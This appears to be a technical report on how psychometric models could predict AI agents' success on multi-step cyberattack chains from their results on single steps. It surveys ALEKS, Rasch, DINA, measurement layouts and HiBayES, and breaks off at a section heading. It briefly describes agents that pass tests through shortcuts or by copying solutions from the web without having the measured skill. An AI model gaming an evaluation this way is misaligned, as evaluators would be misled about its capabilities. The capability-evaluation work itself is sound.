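An item is a type of problem, such as multiplying two binomials, which a test can pose with different numbers each time. The domain is the set of all items. A knowledge state is the set of items a person can solve, and a knowledge structure is the list of possible knowledge states. The list always includes the empty set, for someone who can solve nothing, and the whole domain.

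One of Doignon and Falmagne's examples has four items, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Four items can form 16 sets, but only eight are possible knowledge states, because nobody can solve *b* without *a*, or *c* without *b*. Item *d* has no prerequisites and isn't a prerequisite for anything. If there are no careless errors or lucky guesses, a single answer rules out at least half of the states in each of the two cases below.

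| Items the person can solve | Still possible after passing *c*? | Still possible after failing *b*? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| *a* | No | Yes |
| *d* | No | Yes |
| *a*, *b* | No | No |
| *a*, *d* | No | Yes |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | Yes | No |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | No | No |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Yes | No |

Someone who passes *c* can also solve *a* and *b*, which leaves only *d* to test, and failing *b* implies being unable to solve *c*. The surmise relation records these inferences. It holds from *a* to *b* when every state that contains *b* also contains *a*, meaning that anyone who can solve *b* can also solve *a*.

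If *d* also required *c*, the items would form a single line and only five states would remain: the empty set, {*a*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*} and the whole domain. These are the response patterns of a perfect Guttman scale, so a perfect Guttman scale is a special case of a knowledge structure. A line of *n* items has *n* + 1 states, whereas *n* items with no prerequisites have 2ⁿ.

The surmise relation, like an order of difficulty, is about skill rather than the order of execution. The first step of an attack chain is not a prerequisite of the second in this sense if some agents fail the first but pass the second when started from a prepared state.

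### Several ways to learn the same thing

A knowledge structure is a knowledge space if it is closed under union, which means that combining any two states gives another possible state. If one person can solve only *a* and *b*, and another only *d*, then it must be possible for someone to solve only *a*, *b* and *d*. Doignon and Falmagne justify this by assuming that people can master items one at a time and that knowing more never prevents someone from learning something new. The second assumption may not hold for AI models, because training a model on new material can make it worse at things it could do before.

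An item can have alternative prerequisites because closure under union does not require the items that two states share to form a state. In another published example, solving *d* requires *a* and either *b* or *c*. Both {*a*, *b*, *d*} and {*a*, *c*, *d*} are possible states, but their shared items, {*a*, *d*}, are not. Someone who passes *d* must be able to solve *a* and at least one of *b* and *c*, though passing *d* doesn't show which. Someone who fails *b* may still be able to solve *d*, unless they also fail *c*.

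A surmise system describes such cases by giving each item one or more clauses, each consisting of the item and one sufficient set of prerequisites. A set of items is a possible state if it contains at least one full clause for each of its items. A fixed list of milestones allows only one set of prerequisites for each step, namely all the steps before it.

Doignon and Falmagne also give a realistic example with ten algebra topics and 34 states. In it, graphing a line from its equation has two clauses, or alternative sets of prerequisites. Both clauses include plotting points, adding integers, equivalent fractions and multiplying decimals. One also includes graphing integer functions, and the other includes both dividing expressions with exponents and multiplying binomials.

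Some prerequisites in this example seem to reflect the order in which schools teach topics more than logical requirements. Every state that includes adding integers also includes either equivalent fractions or multiplying a decimal by a whole number, although adding integers does not seem to need either. The inference can still be reliable for students who followed a similar curriculum, but there is less reason to trust it for an AI model that learned differently.

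### Finding the structure

Researchers can build a knowledge structure by asking expert teachers whether a student who has failed every item in a given set is practically certain to fail another specific item. Ten items allow 5,110 such questions, although the answers to some settle many others. Teachers can answer reliably when the set contains one item, but less reliably when it contains several.

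For the harder questions, researchers use test results to estimate how often students who failed two particular items also failed a third. If the share is high enough, they treat as valid the inference that a student who fails the first two will also fail the third. Doignon and Falmagne report that in large domains such as beginning algebra, this second stage removed 99% of the false states left by the teachers' answers.

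Few evaluators of AI agents could do the same, because a typical benchmark compares about ten models, not hundreds of thousands of students. They would have to rely mainly on experts to judge which steps depend on which. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) criticises existing knowledge structures for ignoring uncertainty about the structure itself and for treating different ways of dividing up a subject as mutually exclusive. Both problems would be harder to correct with so few test-takers. If the experts assumed a prerequisite wrongly, evaluators would draw wrong conclusions about the untested steps.

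### Slips and lucky guesses

People sometimes fail items they have the skill for, which is a slip, or pass items they lack the skill for, which is a lucky guess. The basic local independence model, the most widely used probabilistic version of the theory, allows for both. In the form given by de Chiusole, Spoto and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability measures in knowledge structure theory*, the probability of a response pattern *R* is

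P(*R*) = Σ *π*(*K*) × P(*R* | *K*),

where the sum covers every state *K* in the structure and *π*(*K*) is the share of people in that state. If item *i* has slip probability *β*ᵢ and lucky-guess probability *η*ᵢ, then

P(*R* | *K*) = ∏ *β*ᵢ × ∏ (1 − *β*ᵢ) × ∏ *η*ᵢ × ∏ (1 − *η*ᵢ).

The four products cover, in order, the items in *K* the person failed, the items in *K* they passed, the items outside *K* they passed, and the items outside *K* they failed. "Local independence" means that once the state is fixed, a slip or guess on one item doesn't affect the chance of a slip or guess on another.

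Suppose someone takes a test on the eight-state structure in the table, passing *a* and *c* and failing *b* and *d*. No state matches this pattern, so at least one answer must be a slip or a lucky guess. If all eight states were equally likely before the test, and every item has a 10% slip rate and a 5% lucky-guess rate, the person can most likely solve *a*, *b* and *c* and slipped on *b*, with a probability of 56%. There is a 30% probability that the person can solve only *a* and guessed *c*. The probabilities of all the states that contain *b* add up to a 65% chance that the person can solve *b* despite failing it.

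This approach fits AI agents awkwardly. An agent might pass a step in 30% of attempts from the same prepared state. Under the model, this could be a missing skill with a 30% rate of lucky guesses, or a mastered skill with a 70% rate of slips. De Chiusole, Granziol and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of a probabilistic knowledge structure*, expect both error rates to be below 50%, which would make these passes lucky guesses. But an agent that succeeds 30% of the time may be dangerous under either description. Local independence would also not hold if a shared cause, such as refusing the task, made an agent's failures correlate.

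### Choosing the next question

An adaptive assessment uses each answer to decide what to ask next. It starts by giving every state a probability, using earlier students' results if there are any and equal probabilities if not. It then picks an item that the student has about a 50% chance of being able to solve, because a right or wrong answer will be informative. After the student answers, it multiplies the probability of each state that fits the answer by a number greater than 1, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

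The best-known program of this kind is ALEKS, which four to five million students use each year for mathematics and other subjects. *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues, 2021) gives ALEKS's multiplier as about 35 for a correct answer, 5 for an incorrect one and 50 when the student chooses "I don't know". A correct answer counts for much more than an incorrect one because slips are common but lucky guesses are rare, since students usually have to work out and enter the answer themselves.

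With eight equally likely states, the program could start with item *b*, which appears in half of them. A correct answer would raise the probability that the student can solve *b* from 50% to 97%, and an incorrect one would lower it to 17%. After a correct answer, the probability for *a* would be about 99%, so the program would learn little by asking about it and would ask about *d* next.

In practice the structures are far too large to list. The ALEKS test for placing new college students in mathematics courses covers 314 items and has about 10²³ states. Even if every question eliminated half of the remaining states, finding the right one could take 77 questions. The program therefore splits the items into smaller groups and tracks the states of each group separately, using every answer to update all the groups. It asks at most 29 questions that count towards the result, so at least nine-tenths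 of its conclusions are about items the student was not tested on.

### How well the untested items are predicted

To check these conclusions, ALEKS adds one question to each assessment, chosen at random from all the items in the course, and ignores the answer when estimating the student's state. Cosyn and colleagues, who work for the company that makes ALEKS, compared the answers with the program's predictions in more than three million assessments. The last column shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common result.

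| Course | Assessments | Correct answers to the extra question | Accuracy of ALEKS | Accuracy of always predicting the more common result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 162,900 | 39.2% | 80.1% | 60.8% |
| College algebra | 174,073 | 32.2% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| College placement | 2,775,432 | 50.9% | 81.4% | 50.9% |

In the placement test, students correctly answered 84% of the extra questions on items that ALEKS had classed as known and 10% of those on items it had classed as unknown. ALEKS left 17% of items as uncertain, and students correctly answered 45% of the extra questions on those. These results may slightly overstate ALEKS's accuracy, because the extra question sometimes covers an item the student has already been asked about, but this can happen in at most about 9% of placement tests.

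The predictions were much less certain near the limit of a student's knowledge. Students correctly answered about 70% of questions on the most advanced items in their estimated state and about 27% on the nearest items outside it. An evaluator of AI agents would usually be most interested in steps near that limit, since a strong agent's success on the easiest steps is predictable without a theory.

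It's also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the prerequisites. A simpler method might predict nearly as well using only a student's overall score and the difficulty of each item. Doignon and Falmagne report a correlation of 0.67 between predictions and answers in ALEKS, and compare it with an average correlation of 0.36 between single answers and total scores on a Californian algebra exam. But the tests were different, and the Californian one was multiple choice, so lucky guesses would have lowered its correlations. Only a comparison of the two methods on the same answers would show how much the prerequisites add.

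*A Data-Based Simulation Study of Reliability for an Adaptive Assessment* (Doble, Matayoshi and colleagues, 2019) reports a higher figure, a correlation of 0.958 between students' scores on the placement test and scores from simulated retakes. This indicates that the total score is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the program correctly predicts each untested item.

### Do language models follow the same prerequisites?

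No published study appears to have applied knowledge space theory to AI agents' results on attack chains. The closest work concerns school mathematics. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) gave eight language models 4,118 questions from a data set that also contains 18,066 students' answers.

The researchers took their prerequisites from New York State's mathematics standards, which list 480 concepts and the dependencies between them. GPT-4.1 mini labelled each question with the concepts it required. Question A counted as a prerequisite of question B if every concept in A was also in B or was a prerequisite of a concept in B. For each question a model answered correctly, the researchers calculated the share of that question's prerequisite questions that the model also answered correctly.

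As with GPT-4's consistency score, a high share means little unless compared with the model's overall accuracy. The table makes this comparison for the students, the four most accurate models, and one weaker model.

| Test-taker | Correct on all questions | Correct on prerequisites of solved questions | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.6% | 79.0% | 7.4 |
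| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.9% | 86.2% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 1.4 |

For the four most accurate models, solving a question was almost no evidence that they could solve its prerequisites. Mislabelled questions don't seem to be the reason. People checked 400 of the labels and confirmed 317, and on those 317 questions the difference was between −0.1 and 2.2 points for these models and 15.4 for the students.

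Cui and colleagues instead emphasise that students had answered every prerequisite correctly for 72.7% of the questions they solved, compared with 48.2% for the best model. This probably exaggerates the gap. Each model answered all the questions, which had an average of 16 prerequisites each, but a student attempted only some of the questions, and answering every prerequisite correctly is easier when there are fewer to answer.

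The models might still share a structure that differs from the human one. To test this, the researchers measured how many of the questions a weaker model solved were also solved by a stronger one. A score of 0 means the overlap expected by chance, and 1 means the stronger model solved all of them. This is the same calculation as Mokken's H, but with models in place of items. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.38. Some pairs of open models overlapped more, which the researchers think could be due to similar training data.

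The questions that weaker and stronger groups of students could solve overlapped almost completely, but the comparison with the models is uneven. A group counted as able to solve a question if more than half of its answers were correct, so individual students' slips mostly averaged out, while the models' results included all of their slips.

The result counts against using human experts' prerequisites to infer results for untested steps without first checking those prerequisites on AI systems. However, the study does not rule out prerequisites in cyberattacks, where agents might depend on earlier skills more strictly than language models do in school mathematics. The eight models tested are also weaker than the best ones now available.

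### Solving items one at a time

Even a perfectly accurate knowledge state lists only the items that someone can solve separately. Suppose an agent has the skills for all ten steps of an attack chain but slips on each step 10% of the time. Under the basic local independence model, it would pass all ten separate tests about 35% of the time. To complete the chain, it would also have to carry its findings from one step to the next, recover from its own mistakes and stay within its budget. The model has no terms for any of this, and it assumes that the slip rate at each step does not depend on what happened earlier.

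The same difficulty arises in research that applies the theory to human problem-solving. Stefanutti and Albert's *Skill Assessment in Problem Solving* treats combining several sub-problems as a separate mental operation. It defines a skill as the ability to carry out a given sequence of operations, so doing two operations in sequence is a different skill from doing each on its own.

A later branch, procedural knowledge space theory, represents a problem as a set of positions and the moves between them, and a solution as a path through those positions. *Algorithms for the adaptive assessment of procedural knowledge and skills* (Brancaccio, de Chiusole and Stefanutti, 2022) presents an adaptive test of this kind for the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move coloured balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. The method applies to well-structured problems with a finite set of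 positions, and the puzzle has few enough to list. An agent on a cyber range can write and run its own programs, so an evaluator would have no comparable list of moves.

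## Models that combine several skills into one prediction

A knowledge state lists the individual tasks that someone can solve, but a single task may need several skills. To predict the result of such a task, a model has to specify how the skills combine. Psychologists who design tests have developed several such models. In some of their studies, people attempted both the separate parts of a task and the whole task, much as an evaluator might test an AI agent on single steps and on the full chain.

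### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory predicts whether a person will pass an item by describing both the person and the item with numbers. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, uses one number for each:

P(pass) = exp(*θ* − *b*) ÷ (1 + exp(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is the person's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of passing is 50%. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73%. Three units above gives 95%, and three units below gives 5%.

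Statisticians estimate ability and difficulty from a table of who passed which items. A person who passes many items gets a high ability, and an item that few people pass gets a high difficulty. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The estimates also depend on which systems and items are in the table, so an unchanged system's estimated ability can shift when new systems are added. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) describe this as a problem for AI evaluation.

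A single ability also can't describe an agent that is good at finding weaknesses in software but poor at finding its way around a network. Multidimensional models describe each test taker by several abilities.

### Whether one strength can offset another weakness

In a compensatory model, a high ability in one skill can make up for a low ability in another. The usual version adds the abilities together, each multiplied by a weight *w* for how much the item depends on it:

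P(pass) = exp(*w*₁*θ*₁ + *w*₂*θ*₂ − *b*) ÷ (1 + exp(*w*₁*θ*₁ + *w*₂*θ*₂ − *b*)).

In a conjunctive model, an agent needs every skill the task involves in order to succeed. One common version uses a separate Rasch formula to calculate the probability of success on each part of the task, then multiplies those probabilities.

Suppose one agent has an ability of 0 in both of two skills, and another has 3 in the first and −3 in the second. With equal weights and a difficulty of zero, the compensatory model gives both agents a 50% chance of success. The conjunctive model, with a difficulty of zero for each part, gives the balanced agent 25% and the lopsided one 4.5%. Improving the first skill further can't raise the lopsided agent's chance above 5%.

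Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, argue that compensatory models don't suit tasks with sequential stages, because each stage needs correct information from the one before. Great skill at a late stage can't make up for errors in the early ones. The same argument applies between the steps of an attack chain, unless the agent can get around the step where it is stuck. Compensation is more plausible within a step, where an agent that knows little about a system may make up for it by experimenting patiently.

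Researchers often infer how many abilities a test measures from which items people tend to pass together. Embretson and Yang warn that these abilities may not match the stages of the task, since skills in two separate processes can be correlated because the same education develops both. Similar training could produce the same effect in AI models. A single "cyber ability" might then fit the results of existing models well but fail to predict those of a new model with an unusual mix of strengths.

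### Testing the parts and the whole

Susan Whitely, who later published as Susan Embretson, introduced the multicomponent latent trait model in 1980. A latent trait is an ability that researchers infer from test results. She used verbal analogies, such as "cat is to kitten as dog is to what?" People first answered the complete multiple-choice items and later attempted two subtasks made from the same items. In the first subtask, they saw the analogy without the answer options and had to state the rule connecting the words. In the second, they received a correct rule and had to choose the answer that fitted it, so this subtask started from a prepared state, with the correct rule as its golden solution.

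Each component *k* has a Rasch formula with its own ability and difficulty:

*P*ₖ = exp(*θ*ₖ − *b*ₖ) ÷ (1 + exp(*θ*ₖ − *b*ₖ)).

If *C* is the product of all the *P*ₖ, the chance of solving the whole item is

P(whole) = *a* × *C* + *g* × (1 − *C*).

The parameter *a* is the chance of solving the whole item when the person has solved every component, and *g* is the chance of solving it when they have failed at least one. If *a* is 1 and *g* is 0, the formula reduces to the plain product that the milestone method uses. An *a* below 1 allows for people who can solve each component but fail to combine them, while a *g* above 0 allows for guesses and for routes that bypass a component.

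Researchers can estimate both parameters by counting. Embretson and Yang simulated 2,000 people answering 15 items, each with two subtasks, and published how many times each combination of results occurred.

| Subtasks passed | Whole item passed | Whole item failed | Share passing the whole item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8,610 | 4,910 | 64% |
| First only | 2,241 | 5,179 | 30% |
| Second only | 2,110 | 5,184 | 29% |
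| Neither | 353 | 1,311 | 21% |

The first row gives an *a* of 0.64, and the other three rows combined give a *g* of 0.29. If these were an AI agent's results, an evaluator might conclude that the agent often fails to join steps it can do separately and often succeeds by another route.

Neither is true in the simulation. It set each person's chance of solving a whole item to exactly the product of their chances on the two subtasks, then drew all three results separately. For a given person and item, passing both subtasks therefore had no effect on the chance of passing the whole. The shares in the table differ because able people and easy items are overrepresented in the first row. Embretson and Yang explain the 0.64 as the average product of the component probabilities, but that average must be close to 45%, the share of whole items that the simulated people passed.

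The two estimates would also predict individual results poorly. In the simulation, someone with a product of 90% has a 90% chance of solving the whole item, but the formula with *a* = 0.64 and *g* = 0.29 gives 60%. For a product of 10%, it gives 32%. The parameters describe the link between parts and whole only if subtask results are reasonably stable, so that a person who finds the rule today would also have found it while solving the complete item. An AI agent's results can vary from run to run even when nothing else changes, in which case a low *a* would be weak evidence that the agent has trouble combining steps.

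The method also needs successes on the whole task. The simulated items had overall pass rates of 40% to 60%. If an agent never completes the chain in testing, the estimates of *a* and *g* are both zero, whether the agent cannot complete it or would succeed in one run in 400 on average.

### Predicting difficulty from the features of a task

Embretson (1984), in *A General Latent Trait Model for Response Processes*, extended the model so that researchers could predict the difficulty of each component instead of estimating it separately for every item. In the general form, the difficulty of component *k* is a weighted sum of features of the item:

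*b*ₖ = *c*ₖ₀ + *c*ₖ₁*q*ₖ₁ + *c*ₖ₂*q*ₖ₂ + …,

where the *q*s are scores for the features and the *c*s are weights estimated from test results. Embretson and Yang give the example of a question about a short paragraph, which has two components. Understanding the text is harder when its vocabulary and grammar are harder. Deciding on the answer is harder when it takes more inference and depends on more of the text.

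In principle, this would allow a prediction for an item that nobody has attempted if someone can score its features, though its accuracy would depend on how well those features predict difficulty. Embretson and Yang tested the general model on their simulated items, using two features per component. They compared its fit with that of a model that gave every item the same difficulty and a model that gave each item its own. The features achieved 58% of the possible improvement in fit between those two models for the first component and 36% for the second, so much of the variation in difficulty remained unexplained. These figures reflect how the researchers constructed the features and don't indicate how well anyone could predict the difficulty of real tasks.

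Researchers may also be able to estimate the separate abilities from results on whole items alone, because the items differ in which component is hard. If someone fails mostly where the first component is hard, that component is probably their weakness. In the simulation, abilities estimated this way correlated with the true ones at about 0.82, compared with about 0.91 using subtask results alone and 0.93 using both kinds of data. Doing the same with AI agents would require many complete chains that are hard at different steps, and agents that complete some of them.

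Embretson and Yang's *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* presents a later version that suits broader tests, such as school achievement tests, where different items involve different components. This version divides each component into attributes, which allows diagnosis at both levels.

### A data set on synonyms

*Psychometric Modeling of Componentially Designed Synonym Tasks* (Janssen and De Boeck, 1997) applied the multicomponent model to real answers. Belgian secondary-school pupils aged 16 to 18 completed three tasks for each Dutch word they were given. In the whole task, they had to supply a synonym. In the generation subtask, they listed every word that came to mind while searching for one. In the evaluation subtask, they picked the true synonym or synonyms out of four words. For "foggy", the four options were damp, cloudy, blurred and hazy. The final data covered 120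 words and 469 pupils, each of whom worked on about half the words.

Janssen and De Boeck later analyzed the same data in *Confirmatory Analyses of Componential Test Structure Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (1999) and found that the conjunctive and compensatory models fitted about equally well. Letting some words depend more on generation and others more on evaluation clearly improved the fit. Embretson and Yang also cite an analysis in which a two-component version of the multicomponent model fitted well and success depended far more on generation than on evaluation.

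The two kinds of model may have been hard to tell apart because they disagree most about people who are strong in one skill and weak in the other, and hardly any pupils were. In the later analysis, the estimated correlation between generation and evaluation was 0.75 by one method and 0.87 by another. An evaluator who tests a handful of similar AI agents would also struggle to tell which model is right.

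Janssen and De Boeck predicted each word's difficulty in the whole task from its difficulty in the two subtasks, and across six sets of words the prediction accounted for between 81% and 97% of the variation in difficulty. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the weights for the subtasks were fitted to the same 19 to 22 words in each set that they were then used to predict. The figures also don't show how accurately the subtasks would predict whether a particular pupil finds a synonym, because they measure only differences between words.

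The researchers found the parts harder to separate than they had expected. In their preferred model, the generation subtask also measured evaluation, probably because pupils wrote down only words they thought were reasonably good. If the tests of two consecutive steps both measure the same skill, multiplying their success rates counts that skill twice and makes the estimate too low.

On average, pupils also found the whole task slightly easier than the generation subtask, with difficulties of 0.89 and 1.00. If the chance of success on the whole task were the product of the chances of success on its parts, the whole could never be easier than either part. Practice might explain the difference, because the pupils had searched for synonyms of the same words at least six weeks earlier.

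### Skills that a person either has or lacks

The models so far treat ability as a matter of degree. Diagnostic models treat each skill as something a person either has or lacks, and they try to identify the person's skill profile, which is the list of skills they have. In one of the simplest, the DINA model, experts first draw up a table of which skills each item needs. The name stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". An "and" gate is a circuit that gives a positive output only if all its inputs are positive. The noise consists of slips and lucky guesses, which occur at rates *s* and *g* for each item:

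P(pass) = 1 − *s* if the person has every skill the item needs,

P(pass) = *g* if the person lacks one or more of them.

A person who lacks one of five required skills therefore has the same chance of solving an item as a person who lacks all five. The formula is the same as the multicomponent model's if each component is certain to succeed or certain to fail and *a* equals 1 − *s*. A person's skills also determine which items they can solve, so DINA uses the same kind of calculation as the basic local independence model, but starts from skills instead of items.

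Applying DINA to a full attack chain would mean treating the chain as one more item that requires every skill its steps require. An agent with all those skills would complete the chain with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chain's slip rate. As with the basic local independence model, the slip rates of the separate steps don't determine *s*.

With *K* skills, DINA allows 2ᴷ profiles. The attribute hierarchy method, which Leighton, Gierl and Hunka introduced in 2004, assumes that some skills are prerequisites for others and excludes profiles that break that order. For example, four programming skills might be reading a program (A), locating a fault in it (B), writing tests for it (C), and repairing the fault and confirming the repair (D). If B and C each require A, and D requires both B and C, only six of the 16 profiles remain: no skills, A, AB, AC, ABC and ABCD.

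The researchers then write items to match the hierarchy and work out the answers each permitted profile should produce. If there is one item per skill, and each item also requires that skill's prerequisites, the expected patterns are as follows (1 means a pass).

| Skills | Item for A | Item for B | Item for C | Item for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
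| A, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who fails only the item for B fits none of these rows. This person might have all four skills and have slipped on B, or have only A and C and have passed the item for D by luck. One of the original procedures uses an item response model to calculate how probable the mismatches are for each profile, at the ability typical of that profile. If the slip has a 10% chance and the lucky pass a 3% chance, the method assigns all four skills. Later versions have used neural networks trained on the expected patterns for this step.

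Researchers can check the fit for each person with the hierarchy consistency index. They take every item the person passed and look at the other items that need no skills beyond those. Then they count how many of these the person failed:

index = 1 − 2 × failures ÷ comparisons.

The index is 1 for a perfect fit and −1 if every comparison is a failure. The person in the example passed the items for A, C and D, which gives four comparisons and one failure, so the index is 0.5.

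A low index may mean that the person was careless, but it may also mean that the hierarchy is wrong. The second possibility deserves more weight with AI systems, because Cui and colleagues found that when strong language models solved a mathematics question, this was almost no evidence that they could solve its prerequisites. If agents don't follow the experts' hierarchy, the method would misclassify a real inability at B as a slip. No published study appears to have applied DINA, the attribute hierarchy method or the multicomponent model to AI agents' results on attack chains.

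### Capability profiles for single AI agents

All of these models normally need results from many test-takers. Burden and colleagues designed a method to describe one AI system from its own results alone. Researchers first describe each task by its demands, such as how far away an object is. They then draw a network, called a measurement layout, that connects these demands and the agent's capabilities to its chance of success. A program estimates the capability levels that best explain the agent's passes and failures, and reports how uncertain each estimate is.

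The researchers choose how the capabilities combine. Adding them lets strength in one make up for weakness in another, while multiplying them makes every one necessary. Each capability is measured in the same units as the corresponding demand, so its meaning doesn't change when the researchers add other systems to the comparison.

Burden and colleagues first used results from 68 agents on 69 tasks in the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. Their model included a navigation ability, a visual ability, a preference for turning left or right, and a noise level. It multiplied navigation performance by visual performance, because being able to move doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. One agent, which succeeded on 54% of tasks, had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.3. The standard deviation was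 1.1, so the agent's profile was quite uncertain even with 69 tasks and only two abilities.

To test the predictions, the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the tasks and used the agent's profile to estimate its chance of passing each one. For agents with overall success rates between 20% and 70%, these estimates were more accurate than using the overall rate. Agents outside that range pass or fail almost everything, so their results have little variation for a profile to explain.

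The second, harder test concerned object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. One team invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results. A second team, which did not know how the agents worked, tried to reconstruct their profiles using a layout and got about 75% of them right. The method was especially good at finding the cause of failure in agents that understood object permanence but had one weakness, such as difficulty crossing ramps.

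The layout failed to detect "fraudsters", agents that used shortcuts to imitate object permanence, such as going wherever they had last seen the reward. On most tasks this gives the same result as knowing that the reward still exists, and a layout can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same passes and failures. An agent that copies a solution from the web instead of solving a challenge would cause the same problem. Detecting such shortcuts requires tasks on which they fail, or an inspection of what the agent did.

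The layout also made errors when it left out a feature that mattered. One artificial agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout did not record the type of task, so it attributed the agent's failures on other tasks to a lack of object permanence and trouble with platforms. The typical error in the object-permanence score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for the 13 agents built only from features in the layout and 0.28 for all 30 agents. An evaluator of attack chains would rarely know in advance which features matter.

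### Runs, tasks and domains

Some newer statistical work on AI evaluation uses "hierarchical" in a different sense. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from AISI for analysing grouped test results. It groups repeated runs by task, tasks by subdomain (such as a particular benchmark), and subdomains by domain (such as reasoning). This hierarchy describes how the data are organised and doesn't imply that any task is a prerequisite for another.

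For pass-or-fail results, the basic formula is

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*X*₁ + … + *β*ₖ*X*ₖ,

where *p* is the chance of success, the *X*s describe the conditions of the test, such as which AI model attempted it or how much reasoning it could do, and the *β*s are the effects of those conditions. The Rasch model has the same form, with ability minus difficulty on the right-hand side. HiBayES adds effects for the groups and estimates all of them together.

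Estimating success rates for several tasks together lets results from one task inform the estimate for a similar one, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simplified example, an agent fails all five runs of one task but succeeds about 60% of the time on similar tasks, and the evaluator gives those other results the weight of five runs. The pooled estimate is three successes in ten runs, or 30%. With 50 failures in 50 runs instead, it would be three in 55, or about 5%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this approach particularly when an evaluation has fewer than 20 results, because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. The output is a range of plausible success rates, so the evaluator can state how likely the true rate is to exceed a safety threshold.

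Partial pooling would help with noisy step success rates if the steps of a chain were similar in difficulty. If one step is far harder than the others, pooling raises its estimate towards theirs, and with few runs this could hide the difference. HiBayES also doesn't provide a rule for combining the rates, so an evaluator who wants the probability of completing the chain still has to choose one, such as multiplication, and justify it.

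### Data requirements and predictions

Both the multicomponent model and the compensatory model can use parameters estimated from data to link separate tests of the parts to a test of the whole. In the multicomponent model, these parameters are *a* and *g*. Janssen and De Boeck made the link with a compensatory model by estimating how strongly each item in the three synonym tasks depended on each of two abilities. A weighted sum of abilities does not reflect the order of the parts. The multicomponent model's product can represent an ordered sequence, but only if the sequence is fixed and each part starts from the correct result of the part before. None of the models, in its standard form, represents an agent that returns to an earlier step, runs out of budget, or makes mistakes that leave a later step harder.

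The data requirements can also be hard to meet for attack chains. Measurement layouts use many varied tasks instead of many test-takers, but an evaluator may have only a few cyber ranges.

| Model | Data it needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch model | Many test-takers' results on a shared set of items | Success on a single item |
| Compensatory model | The same, with enough variety to separate several abilities | Success on a single item, which can be a part or the whole, regardless of the order of the parts |
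| Multicomponent model | Many test-takers' results on the subtasks and usually on the whole | Success on the parts and on the whole, as a fixed sequence |
| DINA | Experts' list of the skills each item needs, and many test-takers' results | A skill profile and success on a single item |
| Attribute hierarchy method | Experts' prerequisites among skills, and results on items written to match them | A skill profile and the expected results on single items |
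| Measurement layout | One agent's results on many varied tasks with known demands | Success on a new task, with several stages only if the researchers build them in |
| HiBayES | Repeated results labelled by task, domain and AI model | Success rates for tasks, domains and AI models, with their uncertainty |

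## When success on the steps predicts success on the chain

AI agents usually do worse on whole tasks than on their parts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers and concludes that skill at the parts does not reliably carry over to the whole. In one example, a travel-planning benchmark, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual requirements far more often. That gap alone is not evidence against multiplying success rates, because an agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 60% of the time would meet all ten in 0.6% of attempts. To test the milestone method, researchers have to measure both the parts and the whole, then check whether the gap is as large as multiplication predicts.

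### A test with chains of up to 20 subtasks

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, made this comparison for software workflows, not attacks. They gave 19 language models 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks, with five attempts at each. The subtasks involve APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data or actions from each other. Each task gives the model a failed request, an error message with a clue to the cause, and a job to finish. In one task, a login has expired, and the model has to renew it and fetch a live reading.

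The tasks belong to 13 simulated worlds. The researchers built each world one subtask at a time, writing each new subtask to start from the state that a successful run of the earlier ones left. Testing a single subtask is therefore much like testing from a prepared state. To pass a task, the agent must satisfy two checks. One inspects the simulated system to confirm that the agent made the necessary requests, and the other compares its final answer with the correct one, field by field.

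The models passed 92.9% of their attempts at single subtasks and 60.9% of their attempts at 20-subtask chains. In two of the eleven worlds with chains that long, no model ever passed one. The grading in those two worlds checks some middle steps that the instructions do not mention, although a reference solution does pass. Excluding those two worlds, the success rate on 20-subtask chains was 74.4%.

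To predict success on a chain, Wan and colleagues multiplied each model's success rates on the individual subtasks in each world. With two subtasks, the predicted success rate averaged 84.3% and the actual rate averaged 84.4%. The match was partly luck, because large errors for individual worlds cancelled out. With 20 subtasks, the predicted rate was 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time. That is the rate the method would predict for a chain of only about seven subtasks with the same average success rate per subtask.

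### Skipped steps or correlated success

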